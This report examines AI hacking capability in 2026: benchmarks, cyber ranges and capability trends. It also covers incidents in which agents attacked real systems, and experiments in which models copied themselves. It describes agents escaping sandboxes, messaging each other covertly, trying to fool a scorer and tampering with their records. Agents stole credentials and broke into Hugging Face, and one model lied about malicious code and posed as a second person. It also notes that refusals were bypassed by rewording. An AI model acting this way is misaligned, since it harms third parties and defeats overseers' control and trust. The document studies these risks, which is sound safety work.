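In ExploitBench, an agent must exploit 20 serious V8 flaws in real versions of Chrome, according to the security company MindFort. GPT-6 Astra solved all 20. OpenAI then rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months, and the model scored 39.0% on that version, according to noze. The model may have seen discussions of the older flaws in its training data, or the newer flaws may simply be harder, and the two scores aren't enough to tell which. Either way, 39% is probably the better guide to how the model would do against up-to-date software.

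### Simulated company networks

An exploit usually gets an intruder into one machine, but taking over a company's network can require dozens of linked steps. Researchers test models on these longer attacks in a cyber range, a simulated computer network where they can do no harm.

The AI Security Institute's best-known range is The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and must take it over fully. The institute estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

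A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control equipment, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had failed at Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

Both ranges were easy targets in that their designers had put in weaknesses for the attacker to find and left out most of the defences a real company would have. Models did worse when defences were present. PACEbench, a 2025 benchmark, includes chains of linked targets as well as websites behind protective software, and none of the seven models tested could get past that software.

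The AI Security Institute built Zero Energy to find out whether this was still true. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a company network with no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to build, with help from the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the security of its design.

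*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra solved the test in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and made or repaired their own tools. The institute that ran the test had not seen this in its cyber ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

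Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) mentions a setup error that gave the model a head start. The error makes the solving times less reliable, so the test would be worth rerunning without it. But real networks contain setup errors too, and a model that finds and uses one is doing what a competent intruder would do.

OpenAI rates both models as "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". The institute said its results support the rating.

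Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra sounds less dramatic because it found no successful attacks against fully hardened targets. The two findings are compatible, since many of Irregular's targets are individual products whose makers have spent years removing flaws, whereas a network combines many machines, accounts and settings, and one mistake among them may be enough to let an attacker in. An AI system that can't break a well-made browser may still be able to take over a carefully run company's network. The company is usually the more relevant target for the premise about breaking in, although a worm that had to spread across millions of up-to-date devices would need to break the products themselves.

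Irregular also runs its own multi-stage test, CyScenarioBench. GPT-6 Astra averaged a 59% success rate there, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once. That is still far from the perfect record on Zero Energy. A single range tests a model on only one network, which the model may happen to be good at. The institute has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models and expects to test other companies' models later.

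### The trend over time

Comparing models across several years is difficult when each new test replaces one that has become too easy. To get around this, the AI Security Institute calculates a model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Task length is the estimated time a human expert would need, based on actual timings for over a third of the institute's narrow tasks and experts' guesses for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes, given a fixed limit on how much text it could process.

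In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The earlier rate multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8 in a year, and the later rate multiplies it by almost 6.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, going from 16 minutes to 8 hours would take almost two years. Mythos Preview, announced a little over six months after Sonnet 4.5, succeeded every time on all six of the institute's tasks longer than 8 hours. (Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacker of its day, so the comparison exaggerates the jump somewhat.)

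The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, so the institute can't tell how much longer a task the newest models could complete. Without the limit on text, models succeed so often that it can't calculate a time horizon at all. The estimates for long tasks were already uncertain, because they rest on those six tasks and only a few human timings. The doubling time is more reliable, since the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

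Other groups found similar rates with different tasks. METR's results for software engineering, a broader skill, imply a doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, estimated a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024 and every 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus also tested ten security professionals for comparison. Epoch combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was roughly 7 months ahead of the earlier trend, with a margin of error from 3 to 13 months.

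The speed-up in early 2026 was probably real, but nobody has a good estimate of the rate since then. Zero Energy gives only a rough indication of it. Between April and November, the best published result went from completing an attack on a weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts to completing one on a well-defended network in every attempt.

### How far behind the open models are

Open-weight models matter especially for the outward route because no company can cut them off. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that was best at hacking at the time of its tests, performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

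GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, then 4 months old, on the narrow tasks. On the ranges, it did only about as well as Opus 4.5, which was nearly 7 months old. The institute treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck for lack of hacking skill or lack of persistence.

TechInformed reported that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 has since completed The Last Ones and reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Its average was close to that of Opus 4.6, from February. The agencies that ran the test concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody first got it inside and directed it to attack.

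If the gap stays at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model as skilled as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, would arrive between about mid-March and mid-June 2027, within the window of Amodei's forecast. But the institute warns that its estimate is not a prediction of whether open models will repeat the jumps that began with Mythos Preview. They might take longer to do so, and an open model with Astra's skills might need more computing power than most hijacked machines could provide.

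Price could also matter. The institute put the cost of one long range attempt at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts might make up for some lack of skill, at least where a failed attempt doesn't alert anyone.

### What the scores leave out

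The most important omission is human defenders. The institute's spring ranges had no defenders or defensive tools, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy has much better security controls, but Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching. A median run of 15 hours would give a real team time to notice and respond, if it had enough staff and good monitoring. The institute has said it intends to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, so this gap may close.

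Irregular tests evasion, the ability to avoid detection, in a set of smaller tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% and GPT-6 Astra scored 52%. Astra outscored Sol on every other measure Irregular reported except the Elite challenges, where both scored zero. One nearly flat result on a small set of tasks is weak evidence, but a rogue AI would need evasion skills to stay hidden and to spread faster than defenders respond.

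The consulting firm Booz Allen tested models in a live environment, which is a little closer to realistic conditions. It scored them from network traffic, computer logs and intrusion detection data rather than the models' own accounts, so a model is less likely to get credit for something it didn't do. This monitoring records attacks, which is not the same as trying to stop them. Claude Mythos scored 80, followed by Grok-4.5 with 49 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 46. On the hardest test, where models started without a stolen password, Mythos was the only one to break in from outside and take control of the network.

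Booz Allen also found that its ranking depended heavily on the software used with each model. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18 with a score of 13, but this result changed when the firm paired it with additional attack software, as the title of The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* suggests. A low score may therefore mean only that the testers didn't give a model the right tools. The AI Security Institute deliberately uses simple software in its time-horizon tests to keep results comparable, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do.

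Cost is no longer a good reason to dismiss the test results. The lack of cost figures used to be a large gap, because a success rate means little if each success takes a fortune in computing, but testers now often publish them. On Zero Energy, a typical success cost a few hundred dollars at most, and every completed run succeeded, so there were no failed runs to pay for as well. That figure excludes the cost of the people who set up the attack, and it would be higher against a target that removed the intruder partway through.

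Broken tasks are harder to remove. Wang and colleagues did not have a working exploit for every flaw in ExploitGym, so some tasks may be impossible, as some were in OpenAI's July test. The highest achievable score is therefore unknown, and evaluators can't tell whether a model that gives up lacks the skill or faced an impossible task. Ranges can instead be too easy, as the head start on Zero Energy shows. Irregular builds tests from real products, which avoids planted routes but doesn't guarantee that every target has a usable flaw.

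Testers usually switch off a model's safeguards to measure its full ability. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's standard filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit, and in 88% of cases the filters stopped it before it took any action. OpenAI later reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company releases the same underlying model in two forms. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. Anthropic redirected hacking requests sent to Fable 5, the first generation, to the weaker Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performed much like that model.

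The scores without safeguards therefore overstate the risk of people misusing a public model. They are much more relevant to rogue AI, because July's agents ran without such filters and a rogue deployment inside an AI company might well do the same. The scores also apply almost directly to open-weight models, since safeguards barely hindered the institute when it tested them.

Finally, real networks are messier than ranges, with old equipment and undocumented setups. AI Security Institute staff encountered some of this when they spent two weeks using frontier models to look for flaws in a copy of their own research platform. They found and fixed several, including one that let a malicious user impersonate others. The system was defended, but people guided the work, so it is only modest evidence of what models can do alone.

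Real attacks so far look much less sophisticated than the best test results. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's NCSC saw a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks between September and late November, but that none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new. This may be because criminals have little access to the strongest models, or because old weaknesses still work well enough. Most of the models that reached real systems during tests that summer also got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

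## AI agents that broke into real systems in 2026

Hacking tests measure what models can do when told to attack, but in 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google also broke into real systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The known cases happened during training or testing, usually with the normal safeguards off. They are therefore poor evidence of how models behave for ordinary customers, but better evidence of what models do when a task goes wrong and nobody steps in.

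### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's July test used ExploitGym, in which agents try to turn known flaws into exploits. Starting on 7 July, the company launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in its own sandbox. But they all fetched software from the same internal server, and on the evening of 8 July one agent used that server to leave a message asking the others for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July.

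The agent that asked for help had concluded that its task was impossible, and most of the others seem to have gone to the message board because they were stuck too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%. Those tasks made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. ExploitGym's developers put the share of impossible tasks higher, at 30% to 40%. OpenAI's figure may be lower because its scorer accepted correct answers no matter how the agent got them.

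The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without doing the task. They could have submitted those answers for full marks, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check whether they had used the assigned flaw. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected that check, so hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find records showing how the scorer worked.

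On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early on Saturday 11 July, the same agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and that afternoon another agent began running commands there. Agents dropped other projects to help. METR counted 533 agents active on the board during this period, and over 90% of them quickly joined the attack. About 700 took part in total.

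OpenAI says the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access in several clusters, which are groups of linked servers. They ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data, including test material they had identified as possibly useful. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

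The attack slowed at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when many agents, including its main coordinators, stopped at once. METR thinks some outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later, without knowing whose agents had done it.

### What the agents knew

The investigators used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 66 in getting credentials or shared infrastructure more generally. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and getting solutions or records for about 30. METR did not check these classifications closely, so they are approximate, but these two motives lead by enough that they would still be the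 most common despite some errors.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. METR searched a small sample of transcripts, which record each agent's reasoning and actions, and found no agent that had concluded the hacking was an intended part of the test. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents refused. METR describes one that identified the activity as malicious and did not take part. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. When an agent asked the board whether it might email the owner of a private dataset, a second agent vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first obeyed. OpenAI quotes other agents that left after calling the attack unethical. But no agent in the roughly 1,300 transcripts tried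 to tell a human, and METR's search found only three to six that had considered it.

The message board made refusal less likely. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because its instructions did not cover attacking Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the others, occasionally after considerable pressure. This behavior is hard to explain if each agent was only cheating for its own score. OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate with other agents, and the model seems to have extended that collaboration to agents it was never supposed to interact with.

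Agents also tampered with the records of their own actions, but they seem to have done so mainly to fool the automated scorer and rarely to deceive people.

METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the transcripts, although the same model had run about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable, because the investigators traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and found that their data covered well over 95% of the activity. Claims about rare behavior, such as agents planning to deceive people, are less reliable.

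### Earlier warnings and OpenAI's own systems

The trouble had started two months before, on 8 May, when an agent in a training run could not reach the files it needed for a spreadsheet task. It tried to get onto the internet by attacking the shared software server, but failed. On 12 May another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file, and others began to reply. By 26 May agents had found a way onto the internet.

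The spreadsheet case shows that an agent doing office work may also try to break into systems. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a log of such incidents, lists another case outside hacking tests, in which agents doing web research for OpenAI spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages by editing public wikis. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and found edits by OpenAI agents and some failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool. These cases show that agents with ordinary tasks can behave this way, but nobody has published how often they do.

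OpenAI had several chances to act before July. One of its teams noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 26 June agents gained administrator control of the software server, and the next day a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The agents continued until 4 July, when they overloaded the server and it failed. OpenAI repaired the server, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents had a new message board by the next day.

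After the Hugging Face attack, agents attacked OpenAI's own systems again. They regained administrator control of the software server on 13 July, and on 19 July they gained full control of a research cluster and reached stored passwords and keys. In a separate run that day, a different internal model found key material left by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential for itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that this model came from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release.

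A security alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to stop the tests. Early on 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and shut down 311 areas of the server that agents had used for messages. The same day, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised the two companies were investigating the same intruder. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the main model.

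### Tests that were connected to the internet by mistake

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations, and the company later found a fourth incident, from January. In each case Anthropic had given Claude a fictional hacking exercise and told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which had built the test environments, had noticed the error. The instructions also did not specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

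In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Anthropic called this the most serious impact of the first three incidents.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site most people use to install Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to reach its database. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that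 the scenario was staged.

The third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abort its task.

Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had given the models false information. It retracted that judgement in September. In its fuller assessment, it concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning had been biased towards whatever let them continue.

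The evidence for bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic reran the model from various points in the incident, changing what it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not change its behaviour much, and it stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown individual results from the incident without the preceding history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Mythos 5 could evidently interpret the signs, but it did so badly when the correct reading would have meant giving up.

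The internal model kept attacking in most of the reruns, which suggests that its earlier restraint was partly luck. By contrast, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, which suggests that clearer instructions might have prevented some of the harm.

Anthropic then built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so their rate against a real target may be different.

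Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise in the four incidents, which distinguishes them from July's swarm. Its assessment does not cover a later incident involving Mythos 5, in which the AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given agents internet access, as AISI's *Incident Report* explains. Agents in that incident took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of 122 runs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

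The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no harm. In the most serious attempt, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. When an outsider warned that the code was malicious, the model denied it and posed as a second person to support the denial. So Anthropic's finding about concealment in its own four incidents does not hold for the model in general.

Meta and Google also had incidents in tests run by Irregular. On 5 August, Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that Meta had confirmed its Muse Spark model hacked another company after a configuration error gave the model internet access. The model exploited a vulnerability in that company's systems. Meta told Fortune (2026) it would provide a full retrospective, but gave few details at the time about what the model had taken or what its instructions were.

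Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, guessing passwords in one case and using credentials it found in public in the other two. According to Willison's summary of Google's account, the model did no harm and ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real. An OpenAI model in one of Irregular's tests also attacked a real website whose address matched that of a fictional target.

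All of these cases involved one contractor's environments, so they are not independent evidence that testing is unsafe everywhere. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes Irregular as saying that what happened was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". That is a fair description, because the models went through an opening that somebody had left. Gemini stopped each time, whereas Opus 4.7 continued after identifying its target as real. The exercises differed, so this was not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the outcome depends on the model as well as the mistake.

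### Negligence or misalignment

Vishal Misra and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade blame OpenAI's lax security for the July attack. Ajeya Cotra and Dario Amodei see it as misaligned behaviour by a group of agents that didn't do worse mainly because they weren't able to. Cotra's scenario for an AI takeover begins with agents much like these.

There is a lot of evidence of negligence. OpenAI let the June run continue after an alert, and did not give this test the monitoring it already used on many training runs. The company later calculated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. US senators took a similar view of the tests at other companies. In a letter about Meta's incident, they called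 such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026).

The sandbox is a weaker part of the case. OpenAI had tested it, and the agents got out through flaws that the maker of the server software did not know about. Connecting supposedly isolated agents to one shared server was careless, but the agents still had to break out, whereas in Irregular's tests the way out was left open. If models keep getting better at finding unknown flaws, developers will be less able to rely on a sandbox to contain a model that is trying to leave.

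Negligence also can't explain why the agents attacked once they were out. They knew that the task did not cover Hugging Face, and over 90% of those active on the board joined anyway. Part of the explanation may be that the main model was an unfinished prototype. Willison suggested that companies add restraint late in training, so an early model may have none. But GPT-5.6 Sol was already a public product, and the Claude models in the first three of Anthropic's incidents had been through safety training.

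Misra's point that the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do is compatible with misalignment and may explain it, since careless training can produce misalignment. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs behind the main model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them, and that the training then reinforced this. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common. Nobody at OpenAI wanted a model that attacks other companies when it gets stuck, but the company appears to have rewarded steps in that direction.

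The two explanations address different questions, and how much each explains varies by incident. If Google's account is accurate, Gemini's break-ins were almost entirely the testers' fault. Even a well-behaved model might attack a real company if people told it to hack and assured it that everything it could reach was simulated. Mythos 5 had the same excuse at the start of its run, but it then disregarded too much contrary evidence for the excuse to hold. OpenAI's agents had the least excuse, because they had to break out of their sandbox to reach Hugging Face and many of them had noted that they were exceeding their instructions.

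### How far the incidents support the catastrophe argument

The incidents establish the second premise, that AI systems try to break in without authorisation, at least under test conditions. They also give some support to the first premise, since the agents found new flaws in the systems of Hugging Face, a substantial technology company. Most of the other intrusions support it less, because the models used basic methods to get in.

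The evidence on how agents spread is mixed. The agents moved through Hugging Face's clusters in hours, over a weekend, and the company later changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week. But those clusters were connected systems inside one company. No agent copied itself from one victim to another, and the number of agents depended on how many OpenAI launched.

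None of these incidents shows lasting control. When Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, some of the remaining agents mistook this for a fault in an overloaded service and decided to wait, and another posted a note that the credential no longer worked. The closest thing to an exception is the keys left on OpenAI's server, which gave later agents a way back in after the earlier ones had gone. OpenAI's staff closed that route within hours of responding to the alert, but it had stayed open for the previous six days, so access can last for a while if nobody looks for it.

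Amodei's reading, that July's swarm needed only more capability, overlooks that the swarm also lacked a reason to keep what it had seized. The agent that coordinated much of the cheating seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face after other agents found no connection between the company's systems and the test. A more capable swarm with the same aim might have found its clues sooner and left. In Amodei's favour, two-thirds of the agents METR classified showed some interest in gaining access and credentials for general use, and such agents might keep control of other people's machines in case it was useful later. None of the incidents came close to catastrophic harm, and in July the agents had enough access to do more damage than they did.

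### People using agents to attack

Criminals and governments also used AI agents against real targets, but people chose those targets. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had used an AI model to find a zero-day, apparently to attack many victims at once. ChatAI's *Google Thwarts AI-Powered Hacking Operation Targeting Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* quotes Google as saying that it may have prevented the attack by discovering the flaw first.

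The case most like the Hugging Face attack came to light in September. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an intruder, probably after money, who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then set up a group of agents there. The agents collected thousands of credentials in under six hours and solved technical problems without an operator, but they followed instructions the intruder had written.

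Cases of misuse are evidence of how fast and skilled agents are, but not of whether they attack unasked. They are also more common than the accidents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted over eight months in seven areas, including hacking, surveillance and fraud. Misuse matters to the catastrophe argument because a thief or a spy has a motive that July's agents lacked, which is to keep access and profit from it. They can give that aim to agents that would otherwise stop when their task was done.

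## Whether an AI could spread and keep running beyond its developer's control

Programs much simpler than the AI agents of 2026 have spread around the world within hours. Their history is the best guide to how fast hostile software can spread and what stops it.

### How far worms and botnets have spread

| Worm | Year | Machines infected | Speed | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | 1988 | about 6,000 | within a day | institutions disconnected, and programmers shared fixes |
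| Code Red | 2001 | over 359,000 | under 14 hours | needed one unpatched type of web server, and had a preset stopping time |
| Slammer | 2003 | about 75,000 | most of them within 10 minutes | needed one unpatched database product, and network operators blocked its traffic |
| Conficker | 2008 | several million | months | patches, and a coalition that blocked the web addresses it used to get orders |
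| Mirai | 2016 | about 600,000 at its peak | 65,000 in the first 20 hours | needed mostly devices that still had factory-set passwords |

The Morris worm reached about a tenth of the internet at the time, and none of the other worms came close to that share. Code Red infected sixty times as many machines, but the internet had more than 100 million by then, so it reached less than half of 1% of them. One network engineer wrote in the mailing-list discussion *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?* that "350,000 hosts isn't that big of a number any more".

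The Code Red worm shows how the limits work. Moore and Shannon (2001), two researchers at an internet measurement centre in San Diego, recorded its spread in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* by counting infected machines as they tried to connect to addresses where no machine existed. The outbreak began at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July 2001, and at its peak the worm infected more than 2,000 new machines a minute. It stopped spreading at midnight because its author had programmed it to switch to attacking the White House website. That attack was badly designed, and defenders disabled it easily.

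The variety of software on the internet limited how many machines Code Red could infect. The worm tried addresses at random, but it worked only on machines running an unpatched version of one Microsoft web server. Its growth was already slowing before midnight, and Moore and Shannon expected it to keep slowing as fewer vulnerable machines remained uninfected.

Code Red's connection attempts all looked alike, so a network could block them with a simple rule. The University of California, San Diego, did this at 16:30 UTC, six and a half hours after the outbreak began.

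Patching was slower, and hundreds of thousands of owners had still not fixed the flaw a month after it became public. The worm infected even Microsoft's update site, and it reinfected many machines while their owners were trying to patch them. Before the worm was due to resume spreading on 1 August, another participant in the mailing-list discussion predicted that 100,000 to 300,000 machines would be infected again within a few hours. In a later paper, Moore and colleagues concluded that defenders would need measures besides patching.

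Conficker is the closest precedent for a "persistent botnet", and it shows that an infection can persist after its makers have lost control of it. It stayed on millions of machines for years after security companies understood it, because many owners never removed it. But a coalition of companies and internet authorities largely prevented its makers from sending commands to those machines, so the makers got little use from it.

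These outbreaks are only partly reassuring. Moore and Shannon noted that Code Red could easily have destroyed data on the machines it infected, and thought the internet's stability owed an uncomfortable amount to "luck, rather than proactive diligence". Some of the limits came from choices or mistakes by the worms' writers that a more careful writer could have avoided. Most importantly, each worm relied on a few fixed ways to get in. An AI model could look for a different weakness on each machine, so the variety of machines on the internet would be a weaker defence.

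### Models that copy themselves to other machines

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether a model could spread by hacking. They told an agent to break into a server and set up a working copy of an AI model there. The server ran a small website that the researchers had built with one easy flaw and no defences. The agent had to find the flaw, take control of the machine, copy over the model and the software it needed, and start the model. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

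The four Qwen models in the experiment are open-weight, so they could copy themselves. The Claude and GPT models installed the larger Qwen model instead, because their own parameters stay on their developers' computers. The percentages below exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Runs | Took control of the server | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
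| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 96% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 91% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 94% | 33% |

Breaking in was the easier step, partly because the targets were so weak. Most models then failed at moving a very large file and getting complicated software to run. Claude's success rate at this rose from 6% with Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Opus 4.6, released nine months later. Air and colleagues point out that Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4, but with so few runs, the true rate for either could be from about 20% to 50%.

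Refusals were common but unreliable. The largest Qwen model refused 77 of its first 124 runs, and the researchers could often get around refusals by describing the task differently. People who download an open model can also train it not to refuse.

The researchers also tested whether copies could make further copies. In a simulated network, copies of the largest Qwen model succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third. The researchers then tested this on real machines, rented from three companies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the first machine. It copied itself to the second, that copy copied itself to the third, and the next copied itself to the fourth, using a different kind of flaw each time. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then stopped the chain.

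At the 6% to 19% success rates of the largest Qwen model, a copy would need an average of 5 to 17 targets like these to produce one more copy. Each successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes. An outbreak could therefore grow if suitable targets were plentiful and defenders took days to respond. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for organisations to detect an intruder. That figure probably overstates how long a fast-spreading AI would go unnoticed, because it comes mostly from intruders who spread far less conspicuously than Code Red, which attracted attention the same day.

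Copying a model also requires transferring a lot of data. The largest Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes (GB), roughly 300 million times the size of the Slammer worm, which was 376 bytes. Sending it over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take more than two and a half hours. Defenders could look for such transfers, but Air and colleagues note that companies working with AI routinely move files this large, and that the agents did not always use the same method.

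The experiment didn't test whether an AI system could find suitable servers on its own, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main bottleneck. The researchers told each copy which machine to attack and made sure the machine had the right hardware. On the internet, the system would have to find servers that are powerful enough to run it, reachable, and weak enough to break into. The test websites also kept login details where real ones rarely do, so an attacker would usually need more steps to take over a real machine.

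The results apply most directly to cases where someone releases a self-copying AI on purpose. An AI system acting on its own would face extra barriers. If it were a closed model, it would first have to copy its parameters off its developer's computers or recreate itself. It might also need specialised equipment and much more hardware than a Qwen model does. Air and colleagues expect these barriers to weaken, since a capable system could train a smaller model to imitate it or use another model as a substitute.

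Opus 4.6 already made a version of that substitution in the experiment, where it usually managed to install Qwen on the hacked server. This makes Ajeya Cotra's suggestion that rogue agents might set up an open model outside their company more plausible. But the copies would have only Qwen's abilities, and Qwen was much worse than Opus 4.6 at producing further copies.

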